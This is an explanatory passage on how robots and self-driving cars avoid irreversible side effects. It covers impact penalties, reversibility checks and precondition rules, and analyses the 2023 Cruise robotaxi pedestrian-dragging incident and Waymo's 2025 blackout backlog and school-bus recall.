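The new rule's guarantee depends on correct measurements. When 5 percent of readings were wrong, 2 of 1,000 trials contained a hazardous action. There were none at error rates up to 2 percent, and the rate measured on the simulated rover was 0.72 percent. The rule also relies on the designers to list the irreversible actions, and it assumes that a reversible action with a false precondition stops without changing anything. It would therefore allow a gripper to reach into a slot wrongly identified as clear, where the gripper might break something.

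Recent work applies the same division to language-model agents that use software tools. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, distinguish actions that change nothing, actions the agent can undo, actions it can only compensate for (such as sending an email that needs a correction) and actions it cannot reverse. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label tools by their effects and require the user's confirmation before any destructive call.

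### Damage that remains after a return

A robot can also return to its initial state and leave damage behind. In the puck task, the reset reward depends on how far the puck is from its starting point. If the arm broke a vase, the reward would be the same, so the reset would still count as successful. The box-pushing robot could do even more harm by resetting, because it might drag the box over the rug a second time to return it to its starting point.

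Eysenbach and colleagues write that the robot has left no trace if we can't distinguish the state where the task began from the state where the reset ended. That holds only if the sensors register everything that matters. A camera pointed at the puck, for example, won't show a broken vase on the floor. Restore constraints and relative reachability have the same weakness.

A robot can also cause harm before it returns to where it started. If a car soaks pedestrians, they are still wet after it drives back to its starting point.

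*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares checking that the terrain is safe with checking that the rover can get back, in another simulated Mars test. A rover that checked only the terrain soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only its way back explored unsafely, because every state in its model could be reached from every other. The paper concludes that a rover needs both checks.

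A designer who thinks of the vase can include it in the robot's state and in the reset reward. A broken vase would then make every later reset fail, and the robot would ask for help. The robot could learn from this to abort any push that endangers a vase, but only after breaking at least one vase.

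## The Cruise robotaxi of October 2023: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A robot can avoid moving onto something only if its model shows that the thing is there. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi with no passengers stopped in San Francisco with an injured woman underneath it. It then drove on because its software had no record of her position. Cruise was owned mostly by General Motors.

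Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes, and published the analysis with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from that analysis and a law firm's report on the company's conduct.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The woman stepped onto a pedestrian crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

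| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is about 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
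| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good |

During the second movement the car reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Luu's notes on the law firm's report, the software could have moved the car as much as 100 feet. The car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, and the software diagnosed this as a failed wheel-speed sensor.

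Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the robotaxi's first impact either. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected danger at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

Koopman is more critical of the robotaxi's driving. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. He points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. The car also took half a second to start braking after she landed in its lane, and braking immediately would have narrowly avoided hitting her.

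The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the robotaxi's own, and didn't account for what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

The second movement is harder to defend because, according to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out more.

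### Why the car pulled over

A stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, so Cruise designed its cars to respond to many collisions by moving out of the way. Engineers call this goal a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the American vehicle safety regulator, describes how a collision detection subsystem chose between pulling over and staying put. It based the choice on what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed. On 2 October, the subsystem recorded a side collision, which it ranked as less severe than a frontal one, so the car made an "outermost lane stop", moving to the edge of the road. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop.

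The woman was in front of the car. The subsystem relied on lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, to track her, but just before the impact the body of the car hid most of her from them. The sensors detected only a raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The software had been losing and regaining track of her since shortly after the Nissan hit her, and its last estimate of her position was wrong. The subsystem used that estimate to locate the impact.

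The software needed the pedestrian's position and had the wrong one. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian wasn't the problem, because the rule treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians. Exponent therefore rules out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs remained visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so it didn't add a person to its model.

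The map contained another error. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the lane's outer edge, so the software didn't accept the lane as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was even after misjudging the side of the impact.

| Question | In the software's model | On the street |
|---|---|---|
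| Where did the car hit her? | On its side | On its front |
| Is anyone under the car? | No one tracked there | The woman |
| Is the car in an acceptable place to stop? | No | Yes, in the outermost lane |

Pulling over would have been sensible if the middle column had been true. A car that has bumped someone beside it and then stopped in a live lane should probably clear the lane if its path is free. The software followed its rule correctly, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As with the cars that stopped for seagulls, the objective was reasonable, but an inaccurate model led to a bad result.

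The rule itself was also flawed, because it allowed the car to move after a possible collision with a person without establishing where that person was. Koopman says that letting a vehicle make that decision entirely on its own is a poor approach to safety.

### The recall

Cruise filed the recall on 2 November 2023, covering 950 driverless systems with software dating from October 2021 to October 2023. In the filing, Cruise described the defect as a tendency to pull over when the car should stay put, which could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it.

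Cruise used past driving data and simulations to estimate that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under 3 years.

Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then. If such collisions happened once per 100 million miles on average, the chance of at least one in the first 5 million would be about 5 percent. At one per 10 million, it would be about 39 percent. The pessimistic end of the estimate looks more plausible, although a single collision is weak evidence.

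Cruise's remedy was to update the collision detection subsystem. According to the filing, a car with the update "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The filing doesn't explain what the update changed, so it is unclear whether Cruise improved the car's estimate of where an impact occurs or made the rule more cautious when that estimate is uncertain. The second change would protect against more kinds of error.

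There was little opportunity to see how well the update worked. By the time the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased business and none of its software was operating on public roads. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) also records five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. The cars had taken action to avoid all five, but the recall covered only what a car does after a collision.

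More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise later acknowledged that its staff didn't point it out and relied on a video that connection problems disrupted. The law firm found no proof of intent to mislead. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

### Would the earlier remedies have stopped the car?

Neither Exponent nor Koopman tested the remedies from side-effects research against this collision. The analysis below is an inference from how those remedies work when applied to a model that contains no person under the car.

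An impact penalty covers only the changes that the model predicts. Suppose leaving the traffic lane is worth 10, the penalty weight β is 10, and moving the car 20 feet counts as a deviation of 0.2. Then:

- Stay put: 0
- Pull over, as modelled: 10 − 10 × 0.2 = 8
- Pull over, if the model includes the woman and her further injuries add 5 to the deviation: 10 − 10 × 5.2 = −42

The penalty would work very well if the model included the woman, but without her in it, the car pulls over. A β above 50 would have kept the car still, but only by penalising every 20 feet of driving by more than 10, so the car would hardly have driven anywhere. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for a car that has already stopped, unlike for one on the winding road, so the choice of baseline did not cause the failure here.

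A reversibility check would also have let the car move, because a car can back up 20 feet. A reset policy like the puck-pushing robot's would have estimated a high chance of the car getting back. The injuries were irreversible, but the state that the check examines didn't include them, and backing up could have injured the woman again.

A limit on the average penalty works mainly through training. The car would have learned to stay put only if its training had included people trapped underneath it and penalised it for dragging them. Even then, such events are so rare that they would barely affect the average. If one such collision happened every 10 million miles, a penalty of 1,000 each time would add 0.0001 per mile.

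A stated constraint, such as "never move with a person under the car", would not have stopped the car either, because the software would have checked it against its own model, in which no one was under the car. The disk agent with the blank tape would make the same mistake. Ranking harm ahead of the task would also fail, since the predicted harm is zero whether the car moves or not.

The lunar rover's rule blocks an irreversible action while any precondition is unknown. It would have kept the car still if the car's designers had listed driving after a collision as irreversible, with "nobody is under the car" as a precondition, and if the software had treated the missing pedestrian track as a gap in its knowledge. A classical planner counts any fact missing from its state as false, so it would have concluded that nobody was there.

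### Staying put until someone has looked

The software's data gave good reason for doubt. The software had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, then lost her when she was a few feet away. It had braked because something was in the road ahead, and it had registered an impact.

Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane. Moving is better only if

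p × H < B

If H is 10,000 times as large as B, the car should stay put unless p is below 1 in 10,000. After a collision with a suspected pedestrian whose position is uncertain, p is surely far higher than that. But if the software sets p to 0, moving is better however large H is. Raising H therefore doesn't help unless the software also keeps p above 0 when it can no longer see the person.

Estimating p may be difficult. A simpler rule that doesn't require it is for the car to stay where it is after an impact whose cause or location is uncertain. Koopman recommends that a car establish the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath, before it moves. He also recommends that it wait briefly for remote assistance, the staff who can see through its cameras and advise it.

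The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, so if the car had waited a little over 3 seconds, they would have been connected before it moved again. They would probably have understood what had happened. According to notes from a later interview, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps.

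A car that stays put blocks traffic, and another vehicle may run into it. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design the car to move so soon.

### Too many questions at once

The drawback became clear in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may also send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go.

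According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

This can happen quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, when 30 arrive each minute, they keep up. If 60 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

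Asking for help works when cars become uncertain one at a time, but a blackout makes them all uncertain at once. A writer at Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could obstruct the roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

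Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back in waves. It also announced an update that lets cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive, 2025). That seems right when the car can detect the traffic and has data on why the lights are out, but it would be wrong for a car that has just hit something it can't locate.

### A rule for buses that overrode a rule for children

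Another Waymo failure did not involve a missing object. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, such as public and school buses.

The two rules came into conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how cars predicted the intentions of other road users. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus was still signalling traffic to stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

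The older rule about priority vehicles had apparently caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Testing each rule separately would not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from a new prediction that triggered one rule while the other still applied.

Waymo's remedy was a stated constraint. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated the software so that making way for another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This puts safety above convenience, much as Weld and Etzioni's constraints do. The constraint could work because the car had stopped for the bus, which shows that the bus was in its model.

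The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least three more incidents after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes a later incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no collision.

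The constraint applies only if the signals are active, and a person had just given the wrong answer about whether they were. Staying stopped whenever the car's cameras and the remote agent disagreed would have been safer here, though it would have caused a short delay. The board's account is preliminary, and the board was still investigating the cause in March 2026.
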